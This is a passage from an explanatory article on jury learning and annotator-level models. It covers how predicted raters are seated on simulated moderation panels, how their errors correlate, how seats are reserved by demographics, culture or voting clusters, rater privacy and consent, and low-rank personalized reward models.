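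The median probably matters less here than in the problems it was designed for, because a toxicity score can't be off by more than 4 points. In the 2022 test data, 54 raters were Hispanic, male and conservative. If this group held six seats and the model overestimated one member's score by the full 4 points, that person would sit on about 11% of the panels and raise their averages by 0.33. The mean of all the panel averages would rise by about 0.04 and the median by about 0.02, so most of the reduction in the error comes from averaging over many raters.

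Averaging scores within each panel has a larger effect. Suppose nine jurors would score a comment 0.5 and three would score it 3. The average is 1.125, so the verdict is "toxic", although a vote would have gone nine to three the other way. Gordon and colleagues use averages when jurors give scores and majority votes when they give labels. Averaging lets a strong objection count for more than a mild one, which many users will want, but it assumes that one person's 3 means the same as another's.

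### How much the draw matters

The software shows the verdict and how many of the 100 panels reached it. In Gordon and colleagues' sample output, 8 of the 12 jurors on one panel vote "toxic", and 85% of the sampled panels reach that verdict. The 85% measures only how much the outcome depends on which of the suitable raters fill the seats. It is not the share of people who find the comment toxic, or the chance that the verdict is correct.

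The example with groups A and B shows what this leaves out. The figures below assume that panel averages follow a normal distribution.

| Situation | Panels that say "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 12 seats, as above | 72% |
| 4 seats, split equally | 63% |
| 48 seats, split equally | 88% |
| 12 seats, but real scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 within each group | 64% |
| 12 seats, but every real score is 0.2 lower than predicted | 28% |

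The first three rows differ only in the number of seats. A developer can make the panels look more unanimous by adding seats, without learning anything new about the comment or the raters.

The fourth row describes a problem that probably affects most juries. A model trained on squared error predicts each rater's expected score, and expected scores vary less than the ratings people give. Real panels would therefore split more often than predicted ones. The problem in the last row is worse. If the model predicts every score for the comment 0.2 too high, 72% of the predicted panels call it toxic, but only 28% of real panels would. The user can't detect this error from the 72% figure, because all 100 panels rely on the same predictions.

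Small groups can also make the figure misleading. If a dataset contains exactly four raters who fit a description and the user gives them four seats, the same four people sit on every panel. This makes the panels agree more, even if the group is divided. The software rejects a panel only if a group has too few raters to fill its seats. When content moderators composed juries for the 2022 study, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the juror sheets for that reason.

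Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, tested how well predicted disagreement matches actual disagreement. They trained their own annotator-level model on the same toxicity data, with a cut-off at "moderately toxic", and used it to predict which comments would split five raters three to two. About 30% of comments did. Using predicted votes from 100 randomly chosen raters, the model was right about whether the five would split for 70% of comments, no better than always predicting no split. It still ranked comments usefully. Given one comment that split the raters and one that didn't, it identified the one that split them 69% of the time, and 74% when it was given the identities of the five actual raters.

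That is too weak to use divided predictions as a measure of how divided people are, but it can help decide which cases deserve a second look. Venire, a tool for volunteer moderators on Reddit, uses its predictions only to recommend which cases should go to several human moderators instead of one. In a simulation with the toxicity data, Koshy and colleagues took one of a comment's five ratings as the first moderator's decision. If it conflicted with the predicted majority, they consulted a second rater, and a third if the first two disagreed.

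Sending a third of the comments to these small panels produced decisions nearly as consistent with the five-person majority as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, where crowdworkers applied a real rule from a Reddit forum, 60% of the comments had to be sent to get a similar result. Flagging conflicts with the predicted majority also uncovered more disagreements than flagging the comments that most divided the predicted raters. A jury learning system could use its predictions the same way and let real people decide whenever the sampled panels are nearly evenly split.

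### Ten raters who had judged the same comment

To check a panel's predicted verdict, researchers need comments that many people have rated. Gordon and colleagues wanted twelve ratings per comment, but the most they could find was ten. They treated each group of ten as a panel, averaged its members' real ratings, and compared the result with the average of the model's predictions for the same ten people. Across 550 such panels, the mean absolute error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the model that had no information about raters.

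A model can predict an average rating better when it is given the raters' identities, because the average of ten ratings depends a good deal on which ten people gave them. Suppose the whole pool would give a comment 1.2 on average, but the ten people who rated it include several unusually strict ones and gave it 1.6. A model blind to rater identity can at best predict 1.2, while one that uses past ratings to identify the strict raters can get closer to 1.6.

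We can estimate the size of this effect from the spread of ratings. Ratings of the same comment have an average standard deviation of 0.73, so the average of ten random ratings will typically miss the pool's average by about 0.18. A blind model that knew the pool's average for every comment would still be off by that much. Only a model with information about the ten raters can have a lower error, and jury learning's error is still higher, at 0.27. Part of its advantage must come from better predictions of the comment's average, or from raters who vary more than this rough estimate assumes.

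Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found a similar gap with a different model, which was given a description of each rater's demographics and answers to a survey about their online experiences. Its error in predicting a comment's average rating, usually from five people, was 0.41, compared with 0.49 for a model given only the text. The researchers give the same explanation, that the average of such a small group depends on its members' backgrounds and opinions.

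However, more than 91% of the distinct combinations of demographics and survey answers each belonged to only one rater. As in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, some of the gain could therefore come from recognising individual raters.

The model in Venire was right about 82% of individual ratings and 87% of five-person majorities, but the majorities were also easier to guess. Always answering "not toxic" would have been right for 71% of the ratings and 79% of the majorities. In both cases, the model made about 62% as many mistakes as this constant guess, so combining five predictions brought no clear relative gain.

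The main limitation of the 550 panels is that they consist of whoever happened to rate the comments, so they presumably resemble the dataset's mostly White pool. A user who gives half the seats to Black women would create a very different panel, and the model's error for that panel could be larger. The closest evidence is for individual jurors, not whole panels. The model predicted individual jurors on the moderators' more diverse juries with an error of 0.62, about the same as for everyone else.

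DICES-350 would allow a better test, because a researcher could compose twelve-person panels from its raters and compare each predicted verdict with the real one. Xu and colleagues did part of this by averaging predictions over each conversation's raters. Their own model, DEM-MoE, was clearly more accurate than their rebuilt version of jury learning. But they didn't compose panels, so they tested predictions of the pool's average, not of the verdict of a panel with a different make-up.

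Even an error of 0.27 can change the verdict when a panel's average is near the cut-off. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a panel with a predicted average of 1.1 has about a 38% chance of having a true average below 1. With a predicted average of 1.5, the chance is about 7%.

### The errors that averaging keeps

The model's error for a single rater was 0.61. If its errors about ten raters were independent, some would be too high and others too low, and the error of their average would be about $0.61/\sqrt{10} = 0.19$. The measured error was 0.27, so some of the mistakes must point the same way. When every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$, the usual formula for a panel of $n$ is

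$$\text{panel error} = \text{individual error} \times \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Solving for $\rho$ with the measured errors gives about 0.11. Even a value this small limits how much adding seats can reduce the panel's error. A hundred-person panel would have an error of about 0.21, and no panel, however large, would get below 0.20. These figures are rough because they assume the model's individual errors on the 550 comments were typical.

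The term $(1-\rho)/n$, which shrinks as the panel grows, covers mistakes specific to one rater, such as misjudging how strict the rater is or missing a careless rating that no model could have predicted. The first term, $\rho$, stays the same at any panel size because it covers mistakes that affect many jurors at once, such as when the text encoder doesn't recognise a slur or the model pulls dissenters' predictions toward the majority.

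Redrawing the panel doesn't help with shared errors either. A few panels with odd averages have little effect on the median, but an error that raises all the predictions also raises all 100 averages and their median. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is less effective against such errors.

Researchers have measured the same problem more directly in panels of language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with answers from 100 people, and counted the most common human answer as correct. The correlation between the judges' errors averaged 0.39.

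| | Nine language-model judges | Ten predicted raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.39 | about 0.11 |
| Equivalent number of independent votes | 2.2 | about 5 |
| Limit for a panel of any size | 2.6 | about 9 |

The judges' majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

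Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene method and weights based on each judge's accuracy. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

The judges in this study are now old, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models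 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 chose the right answer.

The arithmetic of shared errors applies to jury learning too, but other parts of the comparison do not. All nine judges were trying to give the same correct answer, so a developer could use the best judge alone, which matched the panel on Kohli's main test and beat it on the other two. A predicted juror cannot replace the rest of a jury in this way, because each prediction is of what a different person would say. Agreement also has a different meaning in jury learning. When twelve predicted jurors agree, the model may have missed their differences or the real people may agree too, and only the real people's ratings can settle which.

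The shared errors also have different sources. Kohli's judges are separate systems that make similar mistakes, while predicted jurors all use the same text encoder, so a better encoder could correct a misreading for all of them.

### Panels that change with the comment

With a fixed panel, the same people judge every subject. Gordon and colleagues also let the panel's composition depend on the comment. In their example, six of the twelve seats are permanent. If a tweet contains "#metoo", the other six go to women, and if it contains "#blm", they go to Black raters. They suggest that a developer could instead use software that sorts comments by topic.

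Such a rule can change verdicts abruptly. Suppose women's predicted scores for an insult average 1.2 and men's average 0.7. A panel of six women and six men gives it 0.95, and the comment passes. If the hashtag adds six women to three women and three men in permanent seats, the average rises to 1.075, and the comment fails. Two people could post the same insult and get different verdicts because only one added the hashtag. The hashtag also indicates only the subject, so a comment that defends the movement gets the same panel as one that mocks it.

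Whom a comment might hurt seems to matter more, and Fleisig and colleagues built a model to predict this. One part, based on the language model GPT-2, lists the groups a comment targets. A program then standardises the names, so that "Latinx folks" becomes "Hispanic", and looks for raters whose descriptions match. The other part predicts how each of those raters would score the comment.

The researchers checked the first part on 100 comments they had labelled by hand. It listed exactly the right groups for 58% of the comments and at least partly the right groups for 81%, so the wrong people would have judged roughly one comment in five. A third of the groups it missed were racial, and 23% were religious.

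| Error for members of the target group | Text-only model | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Members who found the comment at least somewhat offensive, on average | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The improvement is consistent, but the error of 0.80 in the last row could easily hide a moderate objection, and that row covers the comments for which consulting the target group matters most. Because each comment has only five ratings, the "group's average" is also often a single person's opinion.

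These errors also don't fully reflect the risk of misidentifying the target group. As Fleisig and colleagues describe the test, the predicted target group determined whose ratings the model had to predict. If the first part mistakes an insult to one group for an insult to another, the second part can still score well by accurately predicting the ratings of people whom the comment doesn't concern. The model also can't select jurors from some groups at all. The dataset records how important religion is to each rater, but the traits used here don't include which religion, so the model can't select Muslim jurors for a comment about Muslims.

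Fleisig and colleagues designed the system partly in response to jury learning. They argue that whoever composes a jury may not recognise which group a comment targets, especially if the insult is coded, and may favour jurors who share their own views. Their method avoids a new choice for each comment, but the researchers still chose in advance to give the targeted group's opinion special weight in every case. They defend this rule by arguing that members of the group bear the harm and usually know most about it. They acknowledge that the rule gives no clear answer when a comment accuses one group of harming another. They recommend using the predictions to flag comments for human moderators or to decide where more ratings are needed, not to replace the group's participation.

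A panel can also change with the item for reasons other than who is affected. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) presents *LLM Jury-on-Demand*, which uses language models as judges and seats those predicted to be most reliable on each text. It works less well on long and complex texts, where even the top-ranked judges struggle.

Selecting the jurors whom the model predicts best would be a mistake, even though jury learning's interface shows the model's past error for each juror. The test data contain only about two ratings per person, too few to tell who is predictable. Models also tend to predict dissenters worst, so a panel of well-predicted raters would contain fewer of the people whom jury learning is meant to include.

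### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

Someone whose comment a panel has rejected, or approved over their objections, might want to know how different the panel would have had to be. Gordon and colleagues answer with a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. Suppose group $k$ has $p_k$ seats and an average predicted score of $s_k$. If the current average is 1 or less, the task is to find new seat numbers $p_k^*$ that solve

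$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1$$

where every $p_k^*$ is a whole number and none is negative. The first expression measures the size of the change, by squaring each group's gain or loss of seats and adding the squares. The conditions keep the panel at twelve seats and require an average above the threshold.

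Suppose three groups with predicted scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.7 hold 6, 4 and 2 seats. The scores across the 12 seats add up to $3.6 + 3.2 + 3.4 = 10.2$, so the average is 0.85 and the comment passes. To reverse the verdict, the total must rise by more than 1.8, to above 12.

Moving a seat from the first group to the third adds 1.1, and moving one from the second to the third adds 0.9. One move is therefore never enough, but there are several options with two.

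| Seats | Average score | Sum of squared changes | Verdict reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 (current) | 0.85 | 0 | – |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.94 | 2 | No |
| 5, 3, 4 | 1.02 | 6 | Yes |
| 6, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 8 | No, because the average must exceed 1 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1.03 | 8 | Yes |

The solution is 5, 3 and 4 seats, with an average of about 1.02. No whole-number change has a sum of squares between 2 and 6, so no smaller change can work. The 4–4–4 panel also moves two seats, but it takes both from the same group, which gives a larger sum of squares than taking one from each of two groups.

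Gordon and colleagues describe the task as a quadratic program that standard software can solve by convex optimisation. Requiring whole seats makes it an integer problem, which can be much harder to solve when there are many groups. With twelve seats and three groups, there are only 91 possible panels, so a computer can check them all. The program as stated also has no upper limit on each group's seats, so a solution could give a group more seats than it has raters in the dataset. A developer would need to add that limit.

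The answer depends heavily on the predicted scores. If the third group's true score were 1.6 instead of 1.7, the 5–3–4 panel would average 0.98, and the comment would still pass. An error of 0.1 is well within these models' margin of error. If individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, only about 54% of panels drawn with this composition would call the comment toxic. It would be more informative to ask for the smallest change that raises the average to, say, 1.2, or that reverses the verdict in 90% of sampled panels.

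Sometimes no counterfactual jury exists. If the third group's score were 0.9, every group's score would be below 1, so no allocation of seats among the three could produce an average above 1. A person who objects to the verdict would then learn that, according to the predictions, giving any of these groups more seats wouldn't change it. Some people within the groups might still find the comment toxic, and a panel chosen by another trait, or by name, could reach the opposite verdict.

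## What a seat reserved for a group represents

In one DICES-350 conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait for them. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Giving a White rater's seat to a Black rater therefore roughly doubles the chance that the seat's vote is "unsafe". But the seat could go to one of the about seven Black raters who did not call the conversation unsafe.

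Most groups are divided like this. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the DIVE image data, Black women's agreement was 0.26 out of a possible 1 with each other and 0.23 with everyone else. One Black woman's rating therefore predicts another's only slightly better than an outsider's rating does. East Asian men agreed with each other a little less (0.21) than with other people (0.23).

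### From a group's average to one juror

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a person's view or behaviour from the average of a group. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less literate than people born in the US. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

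Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals instead of groups so that no group would appear to have a single opinion. Suppose six seats on a panel for the lynching conversation go to Black raters. A model that makes one prediction for the whole group would give all six seats the same vote. Six people drawn at random from the 23 would cast, on average, about four "unsafe" votes and two others. The jury learning software also shows where each juror falls within the range of their group, so a user can see if a juror is unusual.

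The model's predictions partly reintroduce the fallacy. To the extent that the model fills gaps in a person's record with data from similar raters, it infers that person's view from an average, so the predicted members of a group will probably agree with each other more than the real members do.

The verdict then hides whatever disagreement remains. It depends almost entirely on the groups' mean scores, so a divided group has almost the same effect as a nearly unanimous one with the same mean. Someone who hears that a half-Black panel called a comment toxic may conclude that Black people find it toxic, when a large minority of them, or even most, could disagree. Publishing each group's predicted votes beside the verdict would make this mistake less likely, and the software already has those votes.

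A group's average is still reasonable to use when one decision has to cover many people, but it is a fallacy to treat that average as each member's opinion.

### Which traits predicted "unsafe" ratings

Homan and colleagues combined both DICES datasets, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 overall safety ratings. They used a multilevel model, which separates the effects of raters' traits from differences between individual raters and between conversations. In simplified form:

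$$z_{ij} = \beta^\top x_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is how unsafe conversation $j$ seems to rater $i$, and two cut-offs on this scale separate "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". The rater's traits are $x_i$, and $\beta$ contains their effects. The term $u_i$ is the rater's personal strictness, $v_j$ is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is random variation with a standard deviation of 1.

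A simple version of the model gave each trait one effect. An intersectional version let the effects of gender, age, education and phase of data collection differ by race. Because the analysis is Bayesian, the researchers could report the probability that an effect had a given direction and the probability that it was large, which they defined as at least 0.3 on the $z$ scale.

| Trait or combination | Shift toward "unsafe" | 95% interval | Chance the direction is right | Chance the effect is large |
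|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older age (trend across three cohorts) | −0.43 | −0.60 to −0.26 | 100% | 94% |
| Women compared with men, among White raters | 0.24 | −0.16 to 0.63 | 89% | 38% |
| Extra shift for East Asian women | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 | 99% | 91% |
| Extra shift for South Asian women | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 | 94% | 69% |
| Extra shift for Black women | −0.29 | −1.02 to 0.45 | 78% | 48% |

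An "extra shift" is the effect of combining race and gender beyond their separate effects. Only the estimates for age and East Asian women have intervals that exclude zero. For Black women, the data give little evidence on whether the combination matters.

Homan and colleagues conclude that race had no clear effect alone and mattered only in combination with other factors. This is partly because the intersectional version of their model estimates the effect of race alone by comparing only college-educated men in the first phase of data collection. In the simple version, South Asian raters were clearly stricter than White raters (a shift of 1.12) and East Asian raters clearly more lenient (−0.64). The two versions predicted ratings about equally well. Neither includes the rater's country, so the South Asian estimate probably combines the effects of ethnicity and of living in India.

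The estimates also roughly show how much a seat for a Black woman changes a panel. A typical Black woman's estimated strictness is 0.28 units higher than that of a typical White man with the same education on the DICES-350 conversations, but 0.24 units lower on the first phase's conversations. Among people with the same traits, strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.81, so even on DICES-350, a randomly chosen Black woman would be stricter than a randomly chosen White man only about 60% of the time.

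A pattern that holds on average across many conversations can also reverse in a particular one. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe overall, but 67% of the oldest cohort objected to the lynching conversation, compared with 55% of Generation Z.

Another version of the model used experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. For Indigenous women, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% on benign conversations to 53% on extreme ones, while for White women it rose by only 11 points. The extra sensitivity of Indigenous raters was 99% likely to exist but only 23% likely to be large. Indigenous raters without a college education also appeared much stricter, but the interval, −0.23 to 2.75, included zero. The study had only ten Indigenous raters, so the education effect depends on a few people and would be an unwise basis for designing a panel.

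### Strictness or use of the scale

A group may give higher scores because its members see more harm, or because they use the top of the scale more freely. This matters for any jury that averages scores.

Mishra and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing a group's scores with a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. For each score $s$, they calculated $P_s$, the share of items with that score that the reference calls unsafe. If higher scores reliably mean greater harm, $P_s$ should rise with the score. Their measure of this, called monotonic precision area, is as follows for a scale from 0 to 4:

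$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(P_s - \max_{j \le i} P_j\right)$$

Suppose that, among the items one group scored, the share that is unsafe according to the reference is 10% at score 0, 30% at 1, 50% at 2, 70% at 3 and 90% at 4. The group's MPA is 0.67. For a second group, the share is 10% at score 0 and 50% at every higher score, which gives an MPA of 0.27. A 4 from the second group indicates no more harm than a 1, at least as the reference defines harm.

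The other measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a random unsafe item receives a higher score than a random safe one. In simulations, shifting many scores downward lowered this measure but hardly changed MPA. Giving severe items random scores above 0 lowered MPA but hardly changed weighted recall area.

The results depended on whose labels served as the reference. When Mishra and colleagues used the labels of DIVE's policy-trained raters, the Latino and East Asian subgroups had the lowest MPA. These subgroups separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did, but their higher scores were a weaker sign of greater harm. When the reference was the rest of the crowd, the Black subgroups did worst on both measures. A developer who checked only against the crowd might conclude that Black raters respond poorly to harm, but the comparison with trained raters does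 not suggest this.

In the toxicity data, LGBTQ+ subgroups and subgroups that consider religion important also had lower MPA against the crowd. LGBTQ+ raters, who call more comments toxic, may recognise harms that the crowd misses, or they may use the scale differently. These measures don't distinguish between the two explanations, so Mishra and colleagues recommend inspecting the items behind a low result.

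They also suggest selecting the most responsive raters from every group when collecting training data. This would be a mistake for a jury if raters are compared with the crowd, because a group's seats would go to the members who agree most with people outside the group. The researchers do warn against using the measures to exclude whole groups.

### Culture beside demographics

A seat could also go to someone from a particular part of the world. Saakyan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to eight datasets to test whether culture helps explain safety ratings after controlling for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They sorted raters into the cultural zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey and by shared history and religion.

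Adding the cultural zone to the demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but the improvement was small. On average, it reduced the unexplained variance between raters by 4.6%, compared with 5.2% for demographics alone. The largest reduction from culture, 18.5%, came from a dataset in which people from each culture rated different images, so part of it may reflect the images. Without that dataset, the average reduction from culture is 2.7%.

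Suppose demographics and culture together explain 10% of the variance between raters. Two raters who share all those traits would still differ about 95% as much as two raters picked at random, because the typical difference is proportional to the square root of the variance.

These figures understate what a group seat can do, because they measure how strict a rater is overall, not which items the rater objects to. The lynching conversation divided Black and White raters sharply, although race explains little of their overall strictness. Homan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, where raters' identities and beliefs were related to whether they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive, but less so to how they judged vulgar posts or posts in African-American English. A group seat seems most justified when the content is about that group.

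Cultural zones are also broad. The "Latin America" zone includes both Guatemala and the Philippines, so a seat for that zone could go to someone from either country. The datasets don't record which culture raters identify with, so Saakyan and colleagues relied on country of birth, residence or nationality.

### Seats for individuals, voting patterns and experience

A developer can reserve a seat for a particular rater instead of a demographic group. Gordon and colleagues suggest this for characteristics that people describe better in their own words than by ticking a box. In tests of jury learning, this approach allowed the most accurate predictions. The seat also represents the rater's recorded judgments rather than a category.

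A seat reserved for a specific rater is much harder to defend in public than one reserved for a group. Outsiders can understand, check and argue about a rule such as "half the seats go to women". If the seat belongs to rater 2342, they may ask why that person should decide for anyone else. Whoever assigns the seats can also look up how each candidate votes and pick people who will produce the verdicts they want.

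Another option is to **group raters by how they vote**. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method for this that needs only anonymous rater IDs.

1. For each pair of raters, calculate how well they agree on the items both of them labelled, beyond what chance would produce.
2. Convert agreement into distance, so that raters who agree closely are near each other.
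3. Sort the raters into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points. The number of clusters equals the smallest number of ratings on any item, usually three.
4. Give each cluster one label per item by majority vote, and train models to predict the clusters' labels.

In a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, clustering put 11 raters into groups of three, three and five. One rater had supplied 7,982 ratings, but another had supplied only 676, which was too few to train a good separate model. Clustering gives the model more examples of each voting pattern.

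Belay and colleagues tested clustering on 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. Combining one model per cluster gave a higher F1 score than combining one model per rater on 11 of the 15. For emotions in English, with 82 raters, the score was 60.4 with one model per cluster and 46.9 with one per rater, but the 46.9 came from an earlier study with a different setup.

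The tests have two weaknesses as evidence for juries. All the scores measure how well the combined prediction matches the majority label, so they don't show whether the clusters capture minority views. Some of the comparison models also seem to have failed in training. On Nigerian Pidgin, the majority-vote model scored 23.5 and the combined individual models 24.0, while always answering "negative" would score about 23.7, so almost any working model would have beaten those models.

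Clusters should suit a jury in one respect, because their members agree by construction, so any member can represent the others fairly well. But the number of clusters depends on how many ratings each item has rather than on how many points of view exist. The method also needs raters who judged the same items, so it would work on DICES-350 but not on the toxicity data.

A seat for a cluster is even harder to justify publicly. People don't know which cluster they belong to, so they can't complain that it has too few seats. A cluster might also consist of people who misread the instructions in the same way. A developer could describe a cluster afterwards, for instance as "people who object to insults but tolerate swearing", and defend a seat for that outlook. Others could then debate whether the outlook deserves a seat, provided the description fits the cluster.

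Seats can also be reserved for people with particular **attitudes or experience relevant to the item**. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which moral values predicted safety ratings better than demographics did. In the toxicity data, targets of online abuse were stricter than other raters, but people who often saw others targeted were more lenient. A seat for "someone with experience of online abuse" would therefore have to specify whether that person had been targeted or had often seen others targeted.

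A seat reserved for people with relevant experience is fairly easy to justify, because they know something that bears on the decision. A seat for an attitude is harder to justify. Reserving places for people who think online insults are a serious problem comes close to choosing the verdict in advance, and opponents will say so. Information about moral values and experience also has to come from the raters themselves, so it is hard to check, and it costs more to collect than age and gender.

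### Groups that the dataset cannot seat

The rater pool limits all these choices. Homan and colleagues had one non-binary rater, so a seat reserved for a non-binary rater on a panel drawn from their data would always go to the same person. If about half of the Black raters in DICES-350 are women, a seat reserved for a Black woman has around a dozen candidates, and also restricting it to one age band would leave perhaps four.

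Even when a dataset includes raters from a group, the group may not have its own category. Homan and colleagues placed American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander raters in one "Indigenous" category. They merged four Middle Eastern or North African raters into "Other", along with one person who had chosen "Other" and two who preferred not to state their race. This protected a few people's anonymity, but it means that no seat can be reserved for Middle Eastern raters and that a seat for "Other" doesn't represent any community.

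Fixed categories can also confuse the people who compose panels. In Gordon and colleagues' study, two of the 18 moderators chose "Other" to mean "anyone". The software treated "Other" as a category for people who identified themselves that way, so the researchers excluded those juries from their analysis.

The eight datasets of Saakyan and colleagues had few raters from societies that combine traditional values with an emphasis on self-expression, or secular values with an emphasis on economic and physical security. Language models did not reliably fill this gap when the researchers fine-tuned two and prompted two others to predict the judgments of four broad cultural groupings. On the dataset that covered all four, the models did not consistently do better than always answering "unsafe". These were small models, and current ones may do better, but checking that would still require ratings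 from people in the underrepresented societies.

### Privacy and consent

More detailed profiles allow more specific seats, but they also make raters easier to identify. An acquaintance or employer could recognise someone from a rare combination of traits, just as a model can, and the profiles may include religion, sexuality, politics or disability. Saakyan and colleagues list de-anonymisation among the risks of collecting more data about raters.

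An annotator-level model adds a further risk because it predicts opinions that a rater never expressed. Someone who rated 20 comments, none about abortion, may not want others to see a model's prediction of how they would rate comments on that topic. If the prediction is wrong, the rater could get a reputation for views they don't hold.

Raters can protect their privacy by not answering questions about their background, but this excludes them from some panels. In Homan and colleagues' study, 44 raters did not report their race. A developer could still choose them individually or cluster them by their votes, but could not give them a seat reserved by race. Clustering generally protects privacy better because it needs no demographic data, although a long enough record of someone's judgments can also reveal personal information.

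People who agreed to rate comments may not have agreed to serve on juries. Developers can use a model trained on the toxicity data to cast votes in a rater's name on millions of comments, for years, without paying or telling the rater. People's opinions and the meaning of slang change, but the model's predictions will still reflect the rater's views in 2021 unless someone collects new ratings.

A developer could ask raters for explicit permission to model them, set an expiry date on that permission, and let them withdraw. The developer can easily remove a rater from the list of possible jurors, but to remove that rater's influence would have to retrain the model without them, because their ratings also shaped the shared layers used to predict everyone else's ratings.

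Raters could also check the votes the model predicts for them. Gordon and colleagues note that people can see when a prediction is wrong for them, and that such errors could reduce public confidence in the system. Showing raters a sample of their predicted votes and letting them correct mistakes would give the model better data, particularly on the people it predicts worst. The developer would have to stay in contact with raters, which is difficult with anonymous crowdworkers.

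## Panels that choose among a language model's answers

The panels described so far accept or reject text that someone else has written. Predicted jurors can also help choose which answer a chatbot gives. The chatbot drafts several answers to a prompt, a model of each juror scores every draft, and a voting rule uses the scores to pick the one answer the user sees.

Models for this job usually learn from comparisons between two answers, as in RLHF, instead of from scores on a fixed scale.

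### A reward model for each juror

A personal reward model estimates how much one particular rater would like an answer. Let $r_n(x,y)$ be rater $n$'s score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$P(\text{rater } n \text{ picks } y \text{ over } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_n(x,y)-r_n(x,y'))}}$$

If the two answers score equally, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If one answer leads by a point, the rater picks it 73% of the time.

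Few people supply enough comparisons to train a whole model of their own. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' replies in their own conversations. *EXACT* (2026) tests a separate reward model for each PRISM rater, trained on that person's 20 or so comparisons. These models picked the preferred answer only 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the underlying language model.

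Three papers from the spring of 2025 propose nearly the same remedy: *LoRe* by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025). Each treats a rater's score as a weighted sum of a few scoring functions that all raters share:

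$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The functions $\phi_k$ score the answer, and the weights $w_{nk}$ measure how much rater $n$ cares about each score. Researchers call this form "low-rank" because a few columns of weights are enough to fill in a large table of every rater's opinion of every answer.

Suppose three shared functions measure detail, warmth and caution. Answer A scores 2, 0 and 1 on them, and answer B scores 0, 2 and 1. For a rater with weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.5, the weighted total is 2.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so the model predicts an 83% chance that the rater chooses A. For a rater with the first two weights swapped, it predicts an 83% chance of choosing B.

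The weights are a small rater embedding. They multiply features of the text, as in the jury learning network, but the low-rank form does this in one step instead of over several layers.

### Why a new rater needs only a few comparisons

Training estimates the shared functions and the weights together from many raters' comparisons. For a new person, the developer freezes the functions and estimates only that person's $K$ weights. This is logistic regression, which has a single best solution that a computer can find almost instantly.

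In the PRISM experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, accuracy hardly improved beyond six functions, so about six numbers are enough to describe a new rater. Some questions give more information about a rater than others. The comparison of A and B above doesn't show how much a rater values caution, because both answers are equally cautious. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. However, a language model supplied most of the ratings in these experiments.

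Bose and colleagues tested their version on real people's choices. The table gives the share of choices that the models predicted correctly for raters not in the training data.

| Dataset | New raters | Comparisons from each | One model for everyone | Low-rank model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training rater | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
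| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training rater | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

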